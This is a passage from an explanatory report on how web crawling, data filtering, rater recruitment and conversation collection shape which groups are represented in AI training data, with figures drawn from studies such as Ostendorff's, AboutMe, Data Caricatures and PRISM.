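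The real loss is probably smaller than the simulated one, because the simulation took hosts strictly in order, whereas Common Crawl limits how much it takes from each site and gives higher priority to those that have waited longer. However, Ostendorff could use only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so any site that centrality had kept out of the original crawl was missing from both orderings.

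Ostendorff found that central sites mostly don't have much better text, so a developer may have less reason to accept a loss of diversity by favouring them. Depending on which of ten text classifiers scored the pages, crawling in order of centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling in random order. An ideal ordering, based on each host's quality, would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ostendorff also cites an earlier simulation, Craw4LLM, in which a crawler that favoured pages with many incoming links led to a worse language model than a random crawler did. "Quality" in Ostendorff's study means only a classifier's prediction that text will be useful for training, and centrality could still help a crawler discover new sites, which the simulation didn't test. Even so, the director's worry about lower-ranked pages seems a weaker reason for ranking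 sites by centrality.

Ostendorff also examined a crawl of 5.65 million hosts as Common Crawl ran it, which had fetched almost all the pages on most of those hosts. This is the best evidence against the view that low centrality keeps much of a community's text out of the crawl.

However, the percentages count only addresses in Common Crawl's database, and a site's centrality rank limits how many addresses it can have there. A community forum with 5,000 pages, 50 of them in the database, would count as fully fetched once the crawler had collected those 50. A forum that the crawler never discovered won't appear in the figures at all. Common Crawl (2026) also distinguishes between the pages it knows about and those it has never seen, and says that only some sites publish a sitemap accurate enough to give the true fraction fetched.

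The sites with known pages missing from the crawl don't look especially marginalised. Ostendorff estimated that the crawl had left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched, half of them on hosts that were less than 20% fetched. Sites ending in .uk held 23% of the missing pages, and news publishers and scholarly repositories dominated among the hosts that Ostendorff could classify. But the estimate depends on a quality filter trained on English text, which may well overlook missing pages in other languages.

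### How language confuses the comparison

Pooling hosts across languages can mix differences between languages with differences in text quality. In Ostendorff's study, the correlation between a host's centrality and its quality score from the DCLM classifier was −0.083 across all hosts, which suggests that central sites have slightly worse text. But the correlation was +0.064 among English hosts alone and +0.017 among non-English hosts. The sign changes because DCLM, which was trained on English, gave non-English hosts far higher scores (a median of 0.29, against 0.0005 for English hosts), and the reversal implies that non-English hosts are also less central on average. A classifier from the Nemotron family scored English hosts higher, so the direction of the error depends on the classifier.

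It is hard to count the communities that link-based crawling leaves out, because their sites can be rare in a crawl for other reasons. Homophily could explain why sites in a small language are rare, since people mostly link to pages they can read. But there may also just be few such sites, or the crawler may have received a different version of them. Common Crawl's equipment is in the United States, and Baack reports that multilingual sites tend to send it their English pages by default. The loss of top-level domains in Ostendorff's simulation is similarly ambiguous, since many of those domains belong to individual countries.

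The overall mix of languages in crawled data seems reasonable. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared a random billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most-visited websites. The crawl had less adult content and more German, but its languages and topics were otherwise similar. Because the list includes only the most popular sites, however, a small community could be missing from both the crawl and the list.

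### From Reddit votes to text classifiers

Developers discard most of the text a crawler collects. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), one standard set of filters left 13% of a sample of Common Crawl text. When filters remove this much, a modest difference in how they treat two communities can matter more than a difference in how those communities are crawled.

One early approach to filtering relied on Reddit users' votes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted at least three times. Developers also trained classifiers to recognise text resembling such pages. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, using Wikipedia and books as further examples of good text.

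Of all the filters, the one based on Reddit links comes closest to selection through a social network. Someone had to post a link and others had to approve of it, so a community with few members on Reddit had few chances to get its pages included. Baack describes Reddit's users as largely homogeneous. Developers now rely more on classifiers that select educational or generally useful text, although some of the examples of good text used to train DCLM's classifier also come from a Reddit forum.

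*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose pages such filters remove. The researchers found 10.3 million English-language websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, and used those pages to identify each site owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters, one at a time, on another page from each site. Some judge quality, and others check whether the page is in English.

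The classifier based on Reddit links strongly favoured certain interests. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, 43% of game developers' pages and 32% of news and media sites' pages survived. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, home inspectors lost 31% of their pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured composers, conductors and sopranos. The quality scores therefore largely reflect a preference for the subjects in the filters' example texts.

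The filters generally kept more of the individuals' pages than the organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Pages from people in more prestigious occupations scored higher, though the relationship was small.

Filters that identify English caused the clearest regional loss. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though all the sites had already passed an initial check for English. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on the English filters after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, while others were misclassified because they contained foreign names of people, places and products. A developer who keeps only English text may lose pages by people who chose to write in English.

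AboutMe covers neither race nor gender, because few people state them on "about me" pages and guessing would cause errors. It also includes only sites that Common Crawl had found, so it can't show who was missing before filtering began.

### Blocklists and mentions of minorities

Some filters remove any page or sentence that contains a word from a fixed list. Google filtered its C4 dataset with a list of mostly sexual terms, which also removed harmless writing by and about gay and transgender people.

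Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested this list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The gap between the groups is informative, but the list doesn't remove three quarters of all writing about transgender people, because these rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged. Two linguistics students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

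Quality filters can have the opposite effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the blocklist removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men, but a quality filter based on Reddit-upvoted text removed 33.1% and 44.6%, respectively. By these figures, women's share of all the people mentioned would rise from about 21% to about 25% after the quality filter. Both studies measured who the text was about, and a sentence about a transgender woman may have a cisgender author, so they are only indirect evidence about whose writing reaches a model.

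### African American Language in twelve datasets

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked at how a community writes. They searched 12 mostly English training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many, but not all, African Americans use. For instance, "he be driving" describes something a person does habitually. A classifier that other researchers had developed on Twitter posts labelled the documents. For the largest datasets, Deas and colleagues used samples. They found very little:

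| Dataset | Share of documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText (Reddit-upvoted links) | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational text only) | 0.0009% |

Filtering accounts for some of the differences. The published counts for C4 imply that its blocklist removed about 37% of the documents labelled African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of African American Language documents is roughly a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their name for the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen were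 more likely to keep the White Mainstream English documents. The exceptions included two that used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that filters favour formal writing.

Even these small shares may overstate how much of the data the community wrote. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found recognisable features of the language in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Among the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did have these features, the speakers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these didn't seem to be by a human at all. Some came from companies imitating the language in advertisements.

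The shares don't convert neatly into a representation ratio because they count documents, while population figures count people. A person who speaks African American Language at home may write a web page in mainstream English. The study therefore measures the loss of a language variety more reliably than the absence of its speakers.

Deas and colleagues concluded that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and social media posts, but such transcripts are scarce online. If so, relaxing the filters would help only to a limited extent. It may also do little harm, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to lower-quality text.

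### Blocked crawlers and people who write little online

One way to test whether link structure caused a loss is to ask if more incoming links would have prevented it. Extra links could help a site that Common Crawl ranks too low or has never found. They wouldn't help a page that fails an English check, contains a blocklisted word or scores badly with a text classifier, because those filters look only at the text. Reddit votes are an in-between case, since more attention could have brought a page more votes.

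More links also won't help if the site owner has blocked the crawler in robots.txt, a file that Common Crawl obeys. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most-visited websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2025, and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's. Blocking therefore partly offsets the advantage that centrality gives to prominent sites.

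Some kinds of sites are more likely to be missing than others. Among the news outlets in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, 58% of those rated politically neutral blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The study didn't measure blocking by ethnic, linguistic or other minority communities. But some of these communities may do most of their writing on large social media platforms, and Baack notes that sites such as Facebook have long blocked Common Crawl. A community could be very active there, with many connections to other groups, and still contribute almost nothing to the archive.

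*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an active minority of users produces most web content, and that these users come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. A crawl that sampled the web evenly would still reproduce this imbalance. Filters can add to it. The same review reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

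### Has anyone measured homophily and coverage together?

No published study appears to have measured both how strongly a minority community's sites link to one another and how much of its writing a crawler collects. Ostendorff compared centrality and crawl coverage with text quality, but didn't compare centrality with coverage or identify communities. AboutMe and *Data Caricatures* identified people or language but didn't examine links. *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (2021) examined homophily in links between websites, but it grouped the sites by political leaning and didn't look at crawling. Espín-Noboa and colleagues analysed Wikipedia pages and political blogs, but their data can't show what a crawler would have missed.

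Much of the data for such a study is public. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses Common Crawl to track AI-written pages, points out that the archive provides an index of every page in each crawl, along with centrality scores. A researcher can therefore sample pages from the crawl with a known probability of selecting each one. However, the probability that a page on the open web gets into the crawl remains unknown.

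The difficult part is finding the sites that the crawl missed. A researcher would need a list of a community's websites from a source that doesn't depend on links, such as a directory kept by local organisations. They would also have to compare those sites with majority sites of similar age, size and language, because a low share in the crawl could otherwise reflect any of the other causes. They could then check whether the less central sites are the ones missing, and whether those sites are less central because majority sites rarely link to them.

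## Do social networks decide who rates AI answers and whose conversations are used?

A crawler finds pages mainly by following links, but a company can find people to rate AI answers in many ways. It can advertise, set a test, hire through an agency, or ask its current raters to refer others, and only some of these methods depend on social networks. Referrals appear to be a major route into the best-paid rating work, but companies' own decisions about countries, skills and pay have a larger visible effect on who the raters are. The case that social networks affect whose conversations are used is weaker still.

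### Four routes into rating work

On open crowdwork platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a company or researcher posts small tasks, and any worker who meets the stated conditions can take them. Academics now often use a similar platform, Prolific. Dai (2026) points out in *Who is the public?* that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Researchers at a workshop Dai ran were unsure how this pay affects who takes part.

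Other raters work for contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers 160 American data workers at 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Some worked on Google projects for a subcontractor of GlobalLogic, which put two companies between them and Google.

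Expert marketplaces recruit professionals and usually pay them much more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Micro1 and similar platforms as brokers that supply lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists to AI companies, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Many of these people have lost jobs or can't find enough work in their own fields.

OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot, collected conversations and ratings from more than 13,000 volunteers through a public website. About 89% of the 226 contributors who answered its survey were men, a representation ratio of roughly 1.8. The organisers publicised the project largely through online AI communities, so word of mouth could explain the imbalance, but so could greater interest in the subject among men.

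### Referral bonuses at Mercor

Mercor pays people to bring in new workers. Under its *Referral Policy and FAQs*, a referrer receives 20% of what the recruit earns, up to a cap. For hourly work, the cap is four times the recruit's hourly rate, so the referrer stops earning after the recruit has worked 20 hours. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave the median rate as $95 an hour in an interview with Lenny's Podcast (2025). At that rate, a referrer would receive up to $380 per recruit.

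Most of Mercor's sourcing comes from referrals, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor scaled from $1M to $500M ARR in 17 months* (2025), an automated summary of another interview with Foody. This is weak evidence, since the summary gives no percentage and "sourcing" could mean the people who apply rather than those who end up rating answers.

Another of the company's figures makes the claim plausible. On *Know great people?*, a page for potential referrers, Mercor advertises that referred candidates are ten times as likely to be hired. If that is right, they would make up half of all hires even if only one in 11 applicants were referred. Mercor has a reason to make referring sound worthwhile, and part of the advantage could come from referrers choosing well-qualified people. Even so, most hires could easily come through referrals while most applicants apply on their own.

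Referrers don't have to know the people they refer, though. Anyone can refer candidates to Mercor, including people who have never worked there, and one referral link can bring in up to 100 people every 30 days. Referrers can also buy job advertisements on LinkedIn and refer whoever responds. But Mercor encourages them to use their existing contacts too. It lets them upload their LinkedIn contacts to see who matches an open role, and advises them that people they have worked with directly are far more likely to succeed.

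One worker's experience shows why these routes would be hard to classify. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist it calls Katya. She saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering writing work from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer asked her to turn on her camera, and she closed the page. A few weeks later, Mercor invited her to apply, and this time she accepted. If Crossing Hurdles had an arrangement with Mercor, Mercor's records might count Katya as a referral, although no friend or colleague was involved.

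So the share of raters who come through referrals would not be enough to show how much homophily shapes the pool. Mercor would also need to separate personal contacts from strangers who answered an advertisement, and compare referrers' characteristics with those of the people they referred.

### How referrals preserve the starting mix

Even when every referral goes to a friend, homophily's effect on the mix of raters is not obvious. Suppose everyone in the school with 800 students in group A and 200 in group B has ten friends. If six of a typical group B student's friends are in group B, the other four are in group A. Friendship is mutual and group A is four times as large, so a typical group A student has one friend in group B.

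Now suppose the AI tutor company hires a first round of raters, and each of them refers one friend at random for the next round. If x is group B's share of one round, its share of the next is, on average,

next share = 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

Homophily wouldn't keep group B out. If only 5% of the company's starting group belonged to group B, that share would rise to 12.5%, then 16%, then 18%, and would settle at 20%, which is proportional.

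Stronger homophily makes this much slower. If 92% of group B's friends are in group B, only 2% of group A's friends are, and the rule becomes 0.02 + 0.9x. Starting from 5%, group B would reach only 11% after five rounds. A company that started with too many group B students would keep that imbalance for just as long. If the groups never mixed, the first round's composition would never change.

In this simple case, homophily mainly preserves the mix the company started with. It causes a lasting shortfall of its own only if the smaller group also has fewer links per person, as in the growth model from Karimi and colleagues, or if something else makes its members less likely to receive a referral. In practice, Mercor also tells referrers to look for people such as lawyers, doctors and scientists with PhDs, so a group with few members in those professions would stay scarce whoever its members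 were friends with.

The first raters therefore matter a great deal. Mercor's founders began by matching software developers in India with American start-ups by hand over WhatsApp, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors. At the time of its profile, India was still the largest source of people on the platform, followed by the United States. Referrals may have helped preserve India's lead, but India also has a very large number of English-speaking programmers, and $95 an hour buys more there.

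### Ten thousand workers on Mechanical Turk

The best data on links between the people who do this kind of work are more than ten years old. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) drew on about 19 months of fieldwork in India and more than 100 interviews. They found that crowdworkers helped each other open accounts, shared news of well-paid tasks, and sometimes did the tasks together, although many researchers had assumed they were isolated.

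Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, then mapped the links between workers across the whole of Mechanical Turk. They posted a task that paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname, answered nine questions about themselves and their work, and exchanged nicknames with any other workers they knew. A worker could add a link only by entering that person's nickname, which made invented links unlikely. In August and September 2015, 10,354 workers completed the task. Other researchers had estimated that seven laboratories were drawing on a combined pool of about 11,800 workers, so the study came close to a census of active workers.

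Only 13.4% of the workers reported or received any link. Those who did had a median of two links and a maximum of 321. Most links were through online forums where workers discuss tasks. Of the 1,389 connected workers, 994 belonged to one cluster.

Yin and colleagues found clear homophily by country. If American and Indian workers had linked to one another at random, about 25% of those links would have been between the two countries, but 11% were. Indians made up 13% of connected workers, but on average 78% of a connected Indian's links were to other Indians. Workers also tended to link to people with similar experience and task preferences.

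There was no strong, consistent homophily by age, gender or education. This counts against a simple version of the network explanation, in which any minority among crowdworkers ends up on the edge of the network. The nine questions didn't cover race, religion or politics, so the map can't show whether crowdworkers were separated along those lines.

Workers outside the United States would have done badly if selection had followed these links. The published figures imply the following:

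| Way of selecting workers | Share from outside the US | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All workers who did the task | 12.0% | 1 |
| Drawing links at random and taking the people at their ends | 7.5% | 0.62 |
| Taking everyone in the largest cluster | 4.4% | 0.37 |

International workers were slightly more likely than American workers to have any links (16.0% against 13.1%). But they had about half as many links each, and most of those with links were in small, separate clusters where people mostly talked one to one. Referrals that started in the main cluster and followed the reported links could have reached about 44 of the 1,246 international workers.

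Yin and colleagues found that connected workers tended to find their task earlier than unconnected ones, so a popular task that closed quickly might have filled up with connected people. This is only a correlation, since experienced workers use forums more and may also check the site more often. Anybody could take the task while it remained open, so the network's effect on when people arrived is clearer than its effect on whether they did.

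The "Masters" label, which Amazon gives to workers it considers especially good, provides a firmer connection to AI training. In Yin and colleagues' data, 11.4% of connected workers had the label, compared with 6.9% of other workers. Connected workers therefore made up about 20% of Masters but 13% of all workers, so their share of Masters was about 1.5 times their share of the workforce.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers have built their models, reports that most of the raters for Anthropic's early assistant in 2022 were US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification, from whom the company picked the most prolific. Its raters were thus probably better connected than the average worker. But the restriction to the United States excluded every international worker, including the well-connected ones, a far larger effect than any ratio in the table above.

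### The make-up of the rater pools

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in a March 2022 paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Bangladesh has about 2% of the world's people and the United States about 4%, so Bangladeshis were overrepresented among respondents by a factor of roughly 11 and Americans by roughly 4. But 22% of 19 is only about four people, and a couple of different hires would have changed these shares substantially. OpenAI also chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on test questions, which selects for opinions rather than social contacts.

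The next table compares two American pools with approximate shares of the US population. Anthropic's figures come from *Decoding Alignment*, and the later figures come from a survey that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran from April to July 2025.

| Pool | Group | Share of raters | Share of US population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | University graduates | over 70% | 38% of adults aged 25 and over | over 1.8 |
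| Anthropic, 2022 | LGBTQ+ people | 10% | 7% of adults | 1.4 |
| Data workers, 2025 | Women | 52% | 51% | 1.0 |
| Data workers, 2025 | Asian and Pacific Islander people | 9% | 7% | 1.3 |
| Data workers, 2025 | Black people | 8% | 14% | 0.6 |
| Data workers, 2025 | Hispanic people | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

White people were 68% of Anthropic's raters and 80% of the data workers. Whether they were over-represented depends on who counts as White, since they are about 75% of Americans with White Hispanic people included and about 58% without. The survey's percentages add up to more than 100, so some respondents evidently chose more than one category.

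The table doesn't show a general disadvantage for smaller groups, since LGBTQ+ people and Asian Americans both had ratios above 1. The low ratios for Black and Hispanic workers fit the network explanation if mostly White raters were recruiting their friends. But the figures don't show who recruited whom, and they would look the same if the pay had put these workers off, or if they had failed an unfair test or found better jobs elsewhere.

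The survey behind the 2025 figures also recruited respondents through social networks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. If the early respondents were mostly White and passed it to people like themselves, Black workers could be scarce among the respondents without being scarce in the industry. At most 13 of the 160 respondents were Black, whereas a proportional sample would have had about 22. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in a random sample, but this sample wasn't random. The respondents' jobs also ranged from rating search results to writing content, so only some of them produced preference data.

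Working conditions may also increase a group's share of the raters, independently of social networks. In the survey, 34% of respondents reported having a disability, and several said in interviews that they valued the work because they could do it from home and take breaks when they needed them.

Published datasets seldom make these causes easy to tell apart. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how language researchers described their annotators between 2018 and 2025, sorts recruitment into crowdsourcing platforms, the papers' own authors, and other sources. A paper could report all of this fully without showing whether the annotators had recruited one another. We know some of the makeup of the InstructGPT contractors, Anthropic's early raters and the surveyed data workers, but not how each person came to the job. Mercor describes its referral scheme in detail, but the pages describing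 it don't give its workers' race, religion or politics.

### Country rules, language, pay and company choice

Rules about where workers may live exclude people regardless of whom they know. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), which gathers advertisements from 60 platforms, listed 4,968 openings on December 5, 2026. Of these, 96% were remote, but only 18% were open to applicants worldwide. When a Mercor listing gives no location, the company by default accepts applicants only from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which together have about 11% of the world's population.

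The job site counts openings rather than people, and one opening can lead to hundreds of hires. Some restrictions may also have good reasons, such as tax law or a project's need for knowledge of a particular country. Still, they exclude people directly and visibly, whereas the effect of referrals has to be inferred.

Companies can also use country rules to include people. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that technology companies often recruit feedback workers from the Global South. To imitate this, its researchers used Prolific to hire 400 people from countries where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% of the participants were from Africa, which has a little under a fifth of the world's people, so Africans had a representation ratio of nearly 5. The researchers got this result by choosing a platform, a language and a list of countries,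 without any referrals.

Africans who don't speak English still could not be selected, and a table of participants by continent would not show their absence. Expert marketplaces can have a similar bias. Contrary Research describes the recruitment platform Handshake, which entered the AI data business in 2025, as offering educated workers who are fluent in English. Its pool of 18 million students and alumni leaves out most people who never went to university.

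Pay affects who takes a job, but the direction of the effect isn't obvious. $15 an hour is poor pay in most American cities and good pay in many other countries. On Lenny's Podcast, Foody contrasted the undergraduates a company could hire for about $30 an hour with the bankers, consultants and software engineers available at Mercor's rates. By his account, companies first choose the kind of person they want, then set the pay to attract them.

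Brendan Foody of Mercor thinks AI companies increasingly want to improve the skills that bring in revenue, and Mercor can find a group such as award-winning screenwriters within a day of a request. When asked about judging poetry in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody said that the general aim is to produce answers that "power users" would be happy with, and that it was up to the AI companies to balance this against the views of experts. If power users are the target population, a pool full of professionals might represent them fairly well but the public badly.

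Deliberate choice and social networks can also combine to determine who trains a model. Foody recalled that Mercor had hired "all the people" from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to make models funnier. The company hired the whole circle at once, so it didn't need staff to refer their friends. The kind of people the magazine tended to admit would then teach the models what was funny.

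A marketplace could test these explanations using records of how each recruit arrived and a voluntary demographic survey. If referrals caused a group's low share, the group would make up a smaller share of recruits referred by a personal contact than of those who applied directly for the same roles. If the cause were pay, country rules or the required qualifications, its share would be about equally low among both kinds of recruits.

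### Whose conversations reach a training set

Users' conversations reach a developer without any recruitment. A person's influence depends instead on whether they use the product, how much they use it, whether they allow training, and whether the developer keeps what they wrote. For any group these multiply:

ratio in the training data = ratio among users × relative activity × relative rate of sharing × relative rate of surviving the filters

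Each "relative" number compares the group's average with the average for all users. Anthropic's usage index covers the first two steps, because it counts use rather than people. India's index was 0.27 in September 2025, so Indians' conversations would need to pass the last two steps at 3.7 times the average rate to make up a proportional share of the training data. Their share could also end up well below 0.27 of a proportional one, for instance if Indian users opted out more often.

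Groups' shares among users can change quickly. OpenAI and outside economists estimated users' gender from their first names. They found that about 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically masculine names in the months after its release in late 2022, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half had typically feminine names. Women's representation ratio therefore rose from roughly 0.4 to about 1 in under three years. A developer that kept using conversations from 2023 would still have data from the earlier mix of users.

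Social networks could explain this history, since a product that spreads by word of mouth among mostly male programmers would reach women later. But the history fits equally well with ChatGPT becoming easier to use, more useful for everyday tasks, or better known. The gender figures don't show who told whom about it. Anthropic found that use rises with income across countries, which is hard to attribute to friendship.

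Public collections of conversations can also over-represent a group because the ordinary product excludes it. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish what people typed. Russia and China were the largest sources of conversations after the United States, although OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in either country. A free website that needed no account would have been especially attractive there, so access rules probably explain much of this result.

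Researchers also gather conversations and comments that people post themselves. Dai studied posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and argued that they gave a fair view of ChatGPT's users and what they cared about during the period covered, but cautioned that users are only one way to define the public. Homophily is more likely to matter in a forum than in many other sources because a forum selects people through an online community, much as OpenWebText's use of Reddit votes did. Dai also describes the AI Observatory, a new effort to collect as many real transcripts as possible from around the internet. Any such collection will reflect the habits of people who publish their chats.

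Leaderboard votes come from an even narrower group. On Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters have to know the site exists and be willing to test models for no pay, so they are probably enthusiasts more often than casual users. People may hear about the site from friends, but interest in AI alone would draw much the same people.

A few users who click feedback buttons often can supply more ratings than a much larger group who click rarely. Suppose 900 users of a chatbot each press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button once a month, and another 100 each press it 20 times. The frequent clickers are 10% of the users but supply 2,000 of the 2,900 ratings, or 69%. They are overrepresented, as people with many links can be in a network sample, even if none of the users know each other. A developer could reduce the imbalance by limiting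 how many ratings it takes from each account.

The people whose conversations a company uses can also differ from the people who judge them. In a later project for Mercor, Katya rated exchanges between a chatbot and real users, many of whom, according to 凤凰网, seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She scored the chatbot on how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. A count of conversations by country would include those learners, although it was Katya who judged whether the tone suited them.

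## Do under-represented groups want different answers, and can other raters speak for them?

Leaving a group out of the ratings changes the result only if its members would have answered differently. Researchers comparing groups' ratings of AI answers have mostly found real but modest differences, clearer on some kinds of question than on others. People within each group also disagree a lot. The remaining raters could try to answer for the missing groups, but evidence so far suggests people are often wrong about what other groups think.

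### When everyone rates the same answers

People choose different topics when they talk to a chatbot, so the fairest comparison has everyone rate answers from the same pool. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They generated 1,761 answers to requests involving gender, using a model without safety filters so that some answers would be objectionable. Each participant scored five answers for five qualities on a five-point scale. They then used a statistical model to estimate the separate effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

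| Quality | Differences in scores |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 20.9% lower than women |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives 27.9% higher than liberals; Black participants 58% higher than White participants |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black participants 44% higher than White participants |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51 to 60 40.6% lower than younger people |

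Ali and colleagues found no clear gap in helpfulness by gender, politics or ethnicity, and none in toxicity by age, politics or ethnicity. Small gaps could still exist, especially since the sample had too few conservatives.

In this kind of statistical model, the percentages normally refer to odds, so the gaps between groups are smaller than they sound. If half of the women scored an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Similarly, the 44% gap in emotional awareness would mean that if 50% of White participants scored an answer above some point on that scale, 59% of Black participants would.

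Groups that score answers differently may also still prefer the same ones. A group that scores every answer higher for emotional awareness than another group does could still pick the same answer from any pair, and preference data usually record picks. But the gaps in scores did have some effect on training. When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on one group's ratings at a time, the models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models scored nearly five points higher on emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from White rather than Black participants. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did this scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the conservative and Black participants may not have shared its standard for emotional awareness.

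Raters within the same group disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A rater's group therefore does little to predict how that person will score a particular answer. A sample without women would still contain many people who found the same answers toxic, though somewhat fewer.

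### Values, facts and style

The PRISM dataset covers a much wider range of people and topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants first rated how important various qualities were in a language model, using a slider that the researchers converted to a score out of 100. They then had conversations on topics they chose, some of which had to involve their values or something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply.

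Almost everyone thought factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. Scores for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So people seem to agree much more about wanting accurate, well-written answers than about whose values the answers should express, though they could still disagree about which answers are accurate.

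The participants' favourite models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied a lot. Topics may also explain some of it, since the model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and groups differed somewhat in what they chose to discuss. But even when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked questions equivalent to "Does God exist?", their preferences among the replies differed.

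Kirk and colleagues also repeatedly drew a sample of raters, found the model it rated highest, and checked how a wider population rated that model. In the American data, letting 100 White people choose tended to give the whole population a slightly better result than letting a representative sample of 100 choose, but it left non-White people worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White sample.

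Even with ideal sampling, most people wouldn't get their favourite model. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the four or so they saw, compared with about 25% if they had picked at random.

Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did in the largest comparison of this kind. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of the recruitment platform Prolific had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them, and used the choices to rank 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second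 in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a shift of one or two places may mean very little.

A network skews ratings only if it groups people by traits that also divide their preferences. Yin and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers clustered by country but not consistently by age. Selecting raters through that network might therefore have done little to skew ratings by age, where Petrova and colleagues found the largest gap, although older people could be missing from rater pools for other reasons.

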